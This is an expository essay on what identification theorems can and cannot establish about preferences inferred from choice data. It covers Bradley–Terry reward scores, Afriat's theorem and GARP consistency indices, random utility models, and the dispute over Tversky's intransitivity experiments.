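# What identification theorems can and cannot promise about real human preference data

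## What an identification theorem states

Economists, psychologists and AI developers often need to know what people want, but mostly they can observe only what people choose. Each field has built methods for inferring preferences from choices. Economists might infer how much a shopper values goods from her purchases, and AI developers might infer a score for each chatbot answer from a reader's verdicts on pairs of answers. An identification theorem states when such inference could succeed with unlimited data. Under such a theorem, if choices obey certain axioms, the full distribution of the data determines the preferences behind them, up to some stated ambiguity.

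Economists care about identification because they want to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied so little that past data don't directly show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences from choices made under the high tax, then computed what the same consumers would do under other tax rates. By their estimates, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on having inferred the right preferences.

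AI developers, by contrast, need a goal to train a system towards, and often they cannot write one down. This goal is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, and the system learns to get the highest total it can. The rule is obvious for chess but not for cleaning a table, so developers try to infer it from what people do. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, at Google Maps, fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips. Developers of language models mostly use people's judgements instead. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the standard approach, in which a reward model learns scores from comparisons between pairs of responses, and further training then pushes the language model towards responses that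 score well.

In both cases, the inferred preferences have to predict choices that are not in the data, either under a new tax or between answers that nobody has compared. Two sets of preferences can both match every recorded choice but predict different new ones, so it matters whether the data fit one set or many.

### The shared form

An identification theorem starts from axioms that restrict how people choose. An axiom might rule out cycles, for example, in which someone takes A over B, B over C and C over A. The theorem also assumes a behavioural model, which is the rule that turns preferences into observed choices, including any noise. It then assumes that the analyst has unlimited data, meaning the exact distribution of choices rather than a sample from it. The conclusion states what quantity the data and assumptions together determine, and what ambiguity remains.

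*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of how econometricians use the word "identification", gives a general version. Let φ stand for everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, and let θ stand for what the analyst wants to know. Then θ is identified if, given the model, φ uniquely determines it. Two values of θ are observationally equivalent if both are compatible with the same φ, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Statisticians usually define identification in terms of a mapping from parameters to distributions of data. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) reports the rough definition that a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different distributions of data.

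Complete uniqueness is rare, so the conclusion normally includes the words "up to", which have a precise meaning in measurement theory. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give the example of mass. A balance determines mass up to multiplication by a positive constant, because weighing does not determine whether to use grams or pounds. Ordinary temperature scales are less fully determined, because both the size of the degree and the position of zero are arbitrary.

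Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the same form to reward functions. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function R to the data it would generate. They say that f determines R up to a set of transformations T if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when some transformation in T turns one into the other. In their framework, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best course of action for a robot.

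### Three options and three probabilities

Suppose people choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from three options. They choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. The commonest behavioural model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score s and makes the probability of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their scores:

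P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.73 that is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. So A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C. If C's score is 0, B's is 1 and A's is 2.

Under the model, the gap between A and C must now be 2, so people should choose A over C 88% of the time. If the observed figure is 88%, the model fits. If it is 60%, the log-odds are about 0.4, and no scores can make the gap both 2 and 0.4. The "if" part of the theorem is then false, so its conclusion doesn't follow. Software will still return three scores, but they are the closest match to the data, not anybody's true values.

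Nor would this be a quibble about sampling. With a hundred comparisons of each pair, the mismatch would already be about four standard errors.

In the figures 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60, however, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. An analyst who assumes only that people choose the better option more than half the time can still rank the three. But she cannot recover the distances between them, so she cannot predict how often people will choose one over another.

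### Representation, uniqueness, identification and consistency

People who write about preference data often run four claims together, and the example separates them.

Representation is the claim that some set of numbers fits the choice probabilities. Suppes and Zinnes prove it for Bradley–Terry scores under what they call the multiplication condition, which requires that for any three options A, B and C, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C. Their proof constructs the numbers by giving one option any positive number and multiplying by the odds to get the others. If C is given 1, and the odds of A over B and of B over C are both 2.7 to 1, then B gets 2.7 and A gets 7.3, and A's share against C is 7.3 / 8.3, or 0.88 again. The natural logarithms of these numbers are the scores 0, 1 and 2. If A's observed share against C is 0.60, the odds of A over C are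 only 1.5, the condition fails, and the construction gives different answers depending on which option it starts with.

Uniqueness concerns how many other sets of scores would fit the data equally well. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same predictions as 2, 1 and 0, and adding a constant is the only change that leaves the predictions the same. But this depends on the formula. Suppes and Zinnes give several that produce the same probabilities but determine the scores to different degrees. Suppose the model multiplies every gap between scores by an unknown factor k. Then scores of 20, 10 and 0 with k = 0.1 fit just as well as 2, 1 and 0 with k = 1, so the data determine only the ratios of the gaps, not their size. Suppes and Zinnes see little reason to add a parameter like k unless it has a psychological meaning. In work on human preferences, k may well represent how reliably people act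 on what they want. If so, setting k to 1 assumes a level of reliability that these choices cannot determine.

The uniqueness theorem starts from a complete table of probabilities, while identification concerns whether the available data would determine the quantity of interest. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) warn in *Preference Identification* that the word "identification" causes confusion. Decision theorists usually reserve it for the step from a fully known preference to its utility numbers, but *Preference Identification* is about the earlier step from choices to the preference.

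The difference shows when some pairs are never compared. If nobody compares C with anything, the data cannot determine C's score, however many people compare A with B. The uniqueness theorem is still true in that case. If people compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the model identifies all the score differences. The figure of 0.88 for A against C then comes entirely from the model, and if the true figure were 0.60, the data would not show it. The recovery result of Pukdee and colleagues has the same limit, because it covers only pairs that occur in the data.

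A function of the parameters can be identified even when the parameters are not. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call a function of the parameters identifiable if all observationally equivalent values of the parameters give it the same value. The differences between scores meet this definition, but the individual scores do not, since A's score could equally well be 2 or 102.

Lewbel points out that the definition is somewhat circular, because it begins by assuming that φ is knowable. For example, the classical theorems of revealed preference prove that a consumer's demand function, meaning what she would buy at every combination of prices and income, determines her indifference curves. The proofs take this function as given and don't refer to any data. Whether anyone can learn the function is a separate question that needs its own assumptions.

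Finally, an estimation method is consistent if its estimates converge to the truth as the sample grows. In the three-option example, this is easy to achieve because observed frequencies converge to the underlying probabilities. Identification is necessary for consistent estimation but does not generally guarantee it. Lewbel stresses that an identified quantity may have no estimator with the properties an analyst wants.

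Chambers and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always takes the larger. An experimenter works through every pair of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. The full, infinite set of answers would determine the person's preference exactly, assuming that preferences contain no sudden jumps. But after any finite number of answers, some jump-free preference agrees with all of them and still ranks 0 above 1. An experimenter who picks such a preference at each stage never gets closer to the truth. She may even conclude that the person is indifferent between everything, whatever the person's real preference.

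*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019), a later version of the work, solves this problem by also assuming that preferences are locally strict. This means that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very close to x is strictly better than some option very close to y. Together with some technical conditions, this assumption rules out the cases in which estimates fail to converge. Estimates then converge even if people make mistakes, as long as the better option remains the more likely choice, and the analyst does not need to know how often the mistakes happen.

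### Assumptions that data can and cannot refute

Without option C, only one probability is left, and the Bradley–Terry model can match any value between 0 and 1 with a suitable gap in scores. It would fit perfectly whether people chose A over B 51% or 99% of the time. The perfect fit is no evidence for the model, since no result could have counted against it.

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but only n − 1 gaps to adjust, so the model can fail in (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 ways, which is none for two options, one for three and 36 for ten. This count assumes that people compare every pair. If each comparison only links a new option to an old one, as in the chain from A to B to C, the model can match any probabilities, however many options there are.

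Some assumptions cannot be tested with any data of the relevant kind. One is the claim that people choose what they prefer, unless the analyst restricts the preferences they may have, because, as Chambers and colleagues observe, complete indifference is compatible with any behaviour. Another is the assumption that utility is concave (roughly, that extra units add less and less), which no observation can refute in the setting Sydney Afriat studied, where the data are purchases at given prices. To separate a theory's claims from what observation can check, *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2014) defines a theory's empirical content as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to it. The paper shows that axioms of a particular type capture this content. Each such axiom forbids some combination of observations, such as choosing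 A over B, B over C and C over A.

An untestable assumption can be harmless. For example, setting C's score to 0 changes no prediction of the Bradley–Terry model, because the predictions depend only on differences between scores. But it is easy to mistake a substantive assumption for such a convention. Economists who infer rewards from decisions over time often assume that they already know the reward for one action in each state, which Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". If this assumption is wrong, the model can still match the observed behaviour perfectly while its rewards are false. Its predictions about changed circumstances, which are the reason for inferring preferences, can then be wrong.

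### Axioms as descriptions and as standards

An axiom such as "no cycles" can be a claim about how people choose or a standard for how they ought to choose. *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) examines both readings. As standards, axioms can be used to persuade. People may find it odd to be told to maximise a utility function, but many will agree that their choices should not form cycles, and a theorem can show them that this commitment leads to maximising a utility function.

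A representation theorem doesn't make its axioms any more accurate as descriptions of behaviour. It establishes that two statements are equivalent, so the same evidence bears on both. As Gilboa and colleagues point out, if 78% of people in a data set behave consistently with utility maximisation, then 78% behave consistently with the equivalent axioms. The axioms are true of exactly the same people as the formula, even if they sound more plausible. Gilboa and colleagues also recall the psychologist Amos Tversky saying, "show me the axiom and I'll design the experiment that refutes it".

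If the multiplication condition is meant to describe how people choose, the 0.60 shows that it is false of these people. If it is meant as a standard for how they should choose, the 0.60 would imply that they are making a mistake, which is hard to believe. Gilboa and colleagues count behaviour as rational for a person if she would not wish to change it after seeing it analysed. Someone who discovers that her choices form a cycle may want to reconsider them, but few people would feel any need to choose A over C more often because their odds fail to multiply.

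Even if an axiom is a compelling standard for how people should choose, the theorem applies only when the choices they actually made satisfy it. An analyst who regards violations as errors has to infer what people would have chosen without them, which requires a model of the errors as well as a model of the preferences.

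## Afriat's theorem and the consistency of people's spending

Spending is convenient for testing the rule against cycles, because prices show what else a person could have bought. If she buys one bundle of goods when another costs no more, economists say the first is directly revealed preferred to the second. The preference counts as strict if the other bundle costs less, since she could have bought it and kept some money. Direct comparisons also form chains. If she bought x when she could afford y, and bought y when she could afford z, then x is revealed preferred to z, even if she never had to choose between x and z.

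The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids contradictory chains of choices. If a consumer's choices show that x is revealed preferred to y, she must never have bought y when x was cheaper. GARP doesn't restrict what she likes, so a person who spends all her money on liquorice satisfies it.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better will satisfy GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that any finite list of purchases satisfying GARP fits some such function. To rule out complete indifference, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, assume local non-satiation, which means that close to every bundle there is another that the person likes better. If she bought bundle xᵗ at prices pᵗ on occasion t, the following statements are then equivalent:

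- Some locally non-satiated preference ranks each purchase at least as high as everything else she could afford.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uᵗ, and positive numbers λᵗ, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of occasions s and t.
- The purchases maximise some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function.

In the inequalities, uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λᵗ is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to her then. If bundle s would have cost 1 less than the bundle she chose, its utility must be lower by at least λᵗ. A computer can search for suitable numbers by linear programming. If it finds them, they yield a utility function directly:

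U(x) = the smallest, over all occasions t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ)

Each expression in this formula is linear in x, and the minimum of several linear functions is always concave, so this utility function is concave. It fits the purchases whenever any acceptable utility function does, which is why purchases at given prices can never refute concavity.

### What a few purchases leave open

The theorem guarantees that a utility function fits the data, but usually many do. Suppose there are two goods. At prices (1, 2) a person buys 3 units of the first and 1 of the second, and at prices (2, 1) she buys 1 of the first and 3 of the second. Each bundle cost her 5 when the other would have cost 7, so neither is revealed preferred to the other. If both λs are 1, the inequalities require only that the two utilities differ by no more than 2. Observationally equivalent utility functions can therefore rank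 (3, 1) above (1, 3), below it, or equal to it.

Even so, the two purchases limit what she can buy next without violating GARP. Suppose both prices become 1 and she has 4 to spend. If she bought (3.5, 0.5), she would contradict her first purchase, because she could now afford (3, 1), which she bought for 5 when (3.5, 0.5) would have cost only 4.5. The same reasoning excludes every bundle with less than 1 unit of either good. Under GARP, she should therefore buy between 1 and 3 units of each, while the budget alone would allow anything from 0 to 4. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, developed general methods for testing purchases, recovering preferences and forecasting demand without assuming any formula for utility.

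More purchases can further narrow the range of preferences that fit the data, and under some conditions they narrow it to a single preference. *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (Mas-Colell, 1977) gives conditions under which a complete demand function identifies the preference behind it. The main condition limits how abruptly preferences can change between neighbouring bundles. In 1978 Mas-Colell extended the result to growing lists of purchases. As Chambers and colleagues describe it, the extension assumes that purchases respond to income at a bounded rate, and adds a boundary condition on behaviour. Any preferences that fit the purchases must then converge, as the list becomes richer, to the one that generates the whole demand function.

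Chambers and colleagues' convergence theorem concerns choices between pairs, but they also apply it to bundles of goods. If people prefer more to less, an analyst can pick any preference that fits the observed choices at each stage without changing the limit. When people make mistakes, Chambers and colleagues propose choosing the preference that contradicts the fewest observed choices.

These results require prices or pairs that vary widely enough to cover the whole range. Experimenters can arrange this variation, but it is often missing in markets, as with the Danish car tax, which hardly changed. The results also require a stable preference behind the choices.

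### A violation and its size

Suppose a person buys the bundle (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and the bundle (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), so she buys more of whichever good is more expensive. Each bundle cost her 5 when she could have bought the other for 4, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other. Afriat's inequalities would require each bundle to have a lower utility than the other, which is impossible, so no utility function in which more is better can fit both purchases.

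GARP is a pass-or-fail test, but Afriat later proposed a way to measure how badly someone fails. An analyst picks a fraction e and counts a purchase as revealed preferred only to bundles that cost no more than e times what the person spent. The cost-efficiency index is the largest e at which the violations disappear. With e = 0.9, the person's budget of 5 shrinks to 4.5, but the rejected bundle still costs less, so the contradiction remains. With e = 0.8, the budget shrinks to 4, exactly the price of the rejected bundle. Neither comparison is then strict, so the violation disappears and her index is 0.8.

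### How consistently people spend

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues measured the index for 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between two accounts online in 25 rounds, at exchange rates that varied from round to round. The computer then picked one round, chose one of its two accounts with equal probability, and paid 25 euro cents for every point in that account.

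The average index was 0.881. An earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though it used 50 rounds. In the Dutch panel, older participants scored about 5 percentage points below younger ones, and people with low incomes about 3 points below people with high incomes. An index one standard deviation higher for the member who managed the household's money was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after adjustment for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues conclude that the index reflects a decision-making ability that carries over outside the experiment.

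If consistency is a general trait, people who choose consistently in an experiment should also shop consistently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with records from a supermarket chain in southern China. Of the 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months, 1,055 took part in an experiment. Each participant made 22 portfolio choices, dividing tokens between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. For the supermarket data, the researchers treated each month's meat and vegetables as one purchase.

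Only 28.2% of the participants satisfied GARP exactly in the experiment, and 15.5% did so in the supermarket. Average consistency scores look much better. The table gives these averages for the cost-efficiency index and three other measures, along with the scores for the two contradictory purchases above. Higher values mean more consistency for the first two measures and less for the other two.

| Measure | What it reports | Two purchases above | Experiment | Supermarket |
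|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-efficiency index | Largest fraction of each budget at which violations disappear | 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Houtman–Maks index | Largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another | 0.50 | 0.883 | 0.925 |
| Money pump index | Average share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting a violation | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| Minimum cost index | Cost of the cheapest comparisons to drop to end all cycles, as a share of spending | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

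Although the two average indices are nearly equal, people's scores in one setting were almost uncorrelated with their scores in the other (−0.011). Rival measures gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. To see whether the kind of choice explained this, Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three tasks on a screen: the portfolio task, dividing money with a stranger, and buying ham and tomatoes. Scores on these tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41, so scores for choosing food on a screen were more closely correlated with portfolio scores than scores for actual shopping were.

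Measurement error probably explains part of the lack of correlation between the experimental and supermarket scores. Supermarket scores from one pair of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with those from another pair, and scores that unstable cannot correlate strongly with any other measure. The researchers calculated the price of meat as spending per kilogram, so a customer who switched from pork to steak would seem to face a higher price. About 91% of the participants also lived in households of three or more, whose purchases may reflect several people's tastes. Still, an analyst could learn almost nothing from a person's high score in the experiment about whether a utility function fits their grocery records.

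Fewer people pass harder tests of consistency. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three assets, and only 20 of them (13%) satisfied GARP exactly. There are more ways to violate GARP with three goods than with two. With two, every violation includes a pair of purchases that directly contradict each other, but with three, someone can avoid all such pairs and still form a longer cycle. By contrast, *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) found that most participants satisfied GARP, both in the laboratory and in a survey panel of American adults, though very few satisfied the stricter axioms for gambles.

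### Why a high index can be weak evidence

Some sets of budgets can hardly reveal a violation. Suppose both prices stay at 1 while a person's budget rises from 4 to 8, and she always spends all of it. She could not have afforded any bundle that costs 8 when her budget was 4, so no cycle can form, and she gets an index of 1 even if she chooses goods at random. Violations require budgets that cross, meaning that each allows a bundle the other excludes, and shopping data often contain few of these.

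The number of purchases matters too, because new purchases can add contradictions but never remove them. Two earlier studies of supermarket data combined purchases into monthly totals and reported average indices of 0.97 and 0.99. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) instead treated each day's shopping as a separate choice among individual barcoded products, and found an average of 0.508 across 1,664 Danish households.

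That figure may exaggerate the inconsistency. The records contain a price only when a household buys the product, so 98% of the prices were missing, and Crawford and Pless filled the gaps with random draws from other recorded prices of the same product. These draws could create violations that the true prices would not. They also assume that what a household wants today doesn't depend on what it bought yesterday, which is doubtful for anything people store. Crawford and Pless reply that households reporting more stress and anxiety had higher scores, which wouldn't happen if the scores were only an artefact of the data. This suggests that the index reflects something about the households, but it doesn't show that 0.508 is the right level.

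Random choosers can also score well. Chen and colleagues simulated people who chose at random from the budgets in their data. These simulated choosers had an average index of 0.635 for the experiment and 0.847 for the supermarket. The real participants averaged about 0.94 in both, so they scored about 0.31 above random in the experiment but only about 0.10 above it in the supermarket.

A person can get a perfect index of 1 by following a rule that has little to do with what she wants. Someone who puts every point into the first account gets this score because she acts as if only that account mattered. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so she often buys the more expensive one for no benefit. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's choices their mirror image, with the accounts and their prices swapped. A person who cares only about the money should be equally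 happy with the mirrored choices, but adding them lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733.

Finally, the index can rank people misleadingly. In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2022) imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have the same two sets of tastes. One set leads them to spend 10% of their money on the first good and 90% on the second, and the other does the reverse. Alice follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice seems much more consistent, but at the prices in the example both have an index of 0.8. In another example, the index rises as a shopper's two sets of tastes move further apart.

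Echenique also objects to the common description of an index of 0.8 as "wasting" 20% of one's income. He constructs a pair of purchases with that index in which buying each bundle at the other's prices would save 35%. The description does seem to fit the two contradictory purchases above, where the same swap would reduce the total paid from 10 to 8. There is also no natural cut-off for calling someone rational, and Varian once suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons".

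### Cost efficiency and tests of power

The economists Matthew Polisson and John Quah have given the index a more exact meaning, which Echenique recommends. They compare what the person spent with the least she could have spent to reach the same utility. For the contradictory purchases, let utility be the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. Both bundles then have a utility of 4. At either set of prices, she spent 5 when the least she needed to reach that utility was 4, so each purchase was 80% efficient. No utility function in which more is better would make both purchases more than 80% efficient.

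The index is thus the efficiency of a person's worst purchase under the utility function that makes this efficiency highest. Alice and Bob tie because the index doesn't depend on how often someone repeats her worst contradiction. An index of 0.8 doesn't mean that a person lost a fifth of her money, because her real preferences may differ from the utility function that gives the highest efficiency.

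This interpretation treats a violation as a failure to pursue stable preferences efficiently. As Crawford and Pless explain, the same purchases could come from someone who always gets exactly what she wants but whose wants change. The violation alone doesn't show which happened. An adviser could help her reach the same satisfaction for less money if she made a mistake, but would have no mistake to correct if her tastes changed.

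Researchers usually address the problem of weak tests by comparing people with random choosers on the same budgets. Chen and colleagues use a strict version, devised by Laurens Cherchye and colleagues, whose null hypothesis is that a person chooses at random. They keep each person's budgets fixed and shuffle the shares she spent on each good between rounds, up to 10,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions have a higher index than her real choices, she counts as an approximate utility maximiser. By this test, 77% of the participants qualified in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket. Those who qualified in the experiment were no more likely than the rest to qualify in the supermarket.

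However, a test that is good at detecting random choice can still miss the inconsistency that a real person has. Echenique describes two pairs of budgets for three goods. The pairs differ only in which goods are cheap, and random choosers would do equally well on both. But a shopper who switches between two particular sets of tastes would have an index of about 0.2 on one pair and no violation on the other.

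A violation also changes what an analyst can learn about preferences from further data. She can lower e until the contradictions disappear and then look for preferences that fit the remaining comparisons, but this discards sound comparisons along with mistaken ones. With e just below 0.8, neither of the two contradictory purchases is revealed preferred to the other, so she could rank them either way. In the recoverability theorems, each new purchase can only narrow the set of preferences that fit. Once people violate GARP, a new purchase can also lower the index, and the set may then grow.

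## Transitivity when choices are noisy

A violation of GARP can come from a mistake, a change of tastes, or preferences that form a cycle. People often choose differently when they face the same options again, so experimenters present each pair many times to try to separate these explanations. Below, p(x, y) is the share of times a person chooses x when offered x and y.

### Random utility models and the mixtures they leave open

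In a random utility model, every option's utility varies from one choice to the next, and the person picks the option with the highest utility at that moment. Only the order of the utilities affects the choice. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that, if ties never occur, the model is equivalent to assigning a probability to each ranking of the options and having the person draw a ranking at random before each choice and follow it.

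Some choice probabilities cannot come from any such model. For example, adding z to a menu of x and y can never make x more popular, because every ranking that puts x above both y and z also puts x above y. Block and Marschak found a whole family of conditions like this. Let P(x, A) be the probability of choosing x from menu A. For every menu A and every option x in it, they require that

K(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) P(x, B) ≥ 0

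The sum runs over A itself and every larger menu B that contains it, and |B| is the number of options in B. If there are three options in all and A contains only x, the condition becomes

1 − P(x, {x, y}) − P(x, {x, z}) + P(x, {x, y, z}) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the probability that x comes last. In general, K(x, A) is the probability that everything outside A ranks above x while x ranks above everything else in A. Probabilities cannot be negative, so every random utility model satisfies the conditions. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that some mixture of rankings generates the choices whenever all the conditions hold.

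Like Afriat's theorem, this result guarantees that a fitting model exists, but there may be several. Peter Fishburn gave an example with four options. One person ranks them abcd, from best to worst, half the time and badc the other half. Another ranks them abdc half the time and bacd the other half. If a menu contains both a and b, both people split their choices equally between those two. If it contains only one of them, both people always choose it. From c and d alone, both choose each option half the time. The two people are observationally equivalent, meaning that an analyst who knew the exact probability of every choice from every menu still could not tell them apart.

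The two mixtures differ in which preferences occur together. Whenever the first person prefers a to b, she also prefers c to d, whereas the second person prefers d to c whenever she prefers a to b. So if an analyst has just seen someone choose a over b, and her ranking hasn't changed since, the two mixtures give opposite predictions about her next choice between c and d.

This happens because four options have 24 possible rankings, so a mixture has 23 probabilities that can vary freely, but choices from all the menus supply only 17 independent figures. Those figures do identify every K(x, A), including how often each option comes first or last. With three options, choices from all the menus identify the whole mixture, but choices from pairs alone do not. For example, someone who alternates between xyz and zyx chooses each option in every pair half the time, and so does someone who draws equally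 from all six rankings.

### Two tests for choices between pairs

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability of choosing x over z to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. Anyone with one fixed ranking who errs less than half the time on every pair will satisfy the weak condition.

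The triangle inequality is a different condition, and every mixture of rankings satisfies it:

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose someone ranks x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time. Both rankings must hold at once at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, x also ranks above z. So she must choose x over z at least 80% of the time. If she does so only 70% of the time, the left-hand side is 1.1, and no mixture of rankings can explain her choices, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

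Conversely, a person can follow a transitive ranking every time and still violate weak stochastic transitivity. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who meets her student three times a week, always at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, and the meeting places x, y and z rank from nearest to farthest as xyz from the first building, yzx from the second and zxy from the third. Two of the three rankings put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x. So p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both 2/3, but p(x, z) is only 1/3, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. Her choices still satisfy the triangle inequality, because p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) is exactly 1.

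With up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce any pairwise choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequalities for all triples. With six or more, further conditions apply. The figures of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60, which no Bradley–Terry scores could fit, satisfy the inequalities because 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.60 is 0.86, so some mixture of rankings explains them exactly.

### The dispute over Tversky's experiment

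In 1969 Tversky set out to show that some people's preferences really are intransitive. He used five lotteries, a to e. Lottery a gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each lottery after a raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so e gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky expected some people to take the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, but the better chance when the difference was large. They would then choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

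*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky pretested 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each of the eight then chose between every pair of lotteries 20 times, over five weekly sessions. One student took the lottery with the larger prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbouring lotteries, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Tversky reported that five of the eight significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

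In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistical test. When someone's observed choices break a set of inequalities, the best-fitting probabilities that obey them lie on the edge of the permitted region, where the usual chi-square distribution does not apply. With a corrected test, they found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of Tversky's eight participants. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. More accurate methods have since raised the number of significant violators to three, according to Ranyard and colleagues.

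Regenwetter and colleagues objected to the criterion as well as the statistics, because a person whose ranking changes can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having intransitive preferences. They instead tested whether each person's choices could come from a mixture of rankings. Six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree.

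They also ran their own experiment with 18 students and no pretest. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of lotteries in three sets of five, one of which updated Tversky's prizes for inflation. One student significantly violated the triangle inequalities in both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did in the third set, where the prizes were goods such as coffees and paperback books. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that two significant results among 54 tests are no more than we would expect by chance. But both came from the same student and had p-values below 0.01, which would rarely happen by chance.

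A lack of violations could also mean that the test is weak. To check, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated experiments from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings allows. The test detected 77% of them. However, these sets were selected at random, and some intransitive people produce choice shares that a mixture of rankings would also produce.

### Separating errors from changes of preference

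Birnbaum agreed in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) that the evidence for intransitivity was weak, but argued that choice shares could not settle the question. The table shows four imaginary people, adapted from examples in that paper and in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021). "The cycle" means preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x.

| What the person prefers | x over y | y over z | x over z | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
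|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xyz, yzx and zxy, a third of the time each | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Holds |
| The cycle two-thirds of the time, its reverse one-third | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Holds |
| Always xyz, with errors in 10%, 10% and 30% of choices | 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | Fails |
| xyz, the cycle and its reverse, a third of the time each | 67% | 67% | 67% | Holds | Holds |

The first two people have identical choice shares, although the first person's preferences are always transitive and the second's never are. The third person has one transitive ranking and fails the triangle inequality only because she makes mistakes. The fourth passes both tests, although her preferences form a cycle two-thirds of the time.

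Birnbaum's solution is to ask each question twice within a short session and study the pattern of answers. His "true and error" model assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during the session and her errors are independent of one another. If her error rate on a question is e, she contradicts herself with probability 2e(1 − e), because she must be right once and wrong once, in either order. Contradictions in 18% of cases therefore imply an error rate of 10%. With error rates for all three pairs, an analyst can estimate how common each pattern of true preferences is, including the two cycles.

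The test that Regenwetter and colleagues used assumes that every choice is an independent draw from the same mixture. Birnbaum re-examined their data and found that 15 of the 18 students answered more similarly in repetitions that were close together in time. This pattern is strong evidence against independence, and we would expect it if preferences drift during an experiment.

In 2018 Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 people to choose between lotteries designed to produce a different kind of cycle. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. In one set, x paid £15, £15 or £3, y always paid £10, and z paid £27, £5 or £5. If each lottery is played separately, x beats y two times in three, y beats z two times in three, and z beats x five times in nine. Someone who always picks the likelier winner will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna used 11 such triples, asked each question twice,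 and found some cycles in the predicted direction and more in the opposite one. In a 2020 reanalysis using the true and error model, Birnbaum estimated that 11% of true preference patterns were cycles of the predicted kind and 18% were the reverse. The evidence for cycles was statistically significant for four of the 11 triples.

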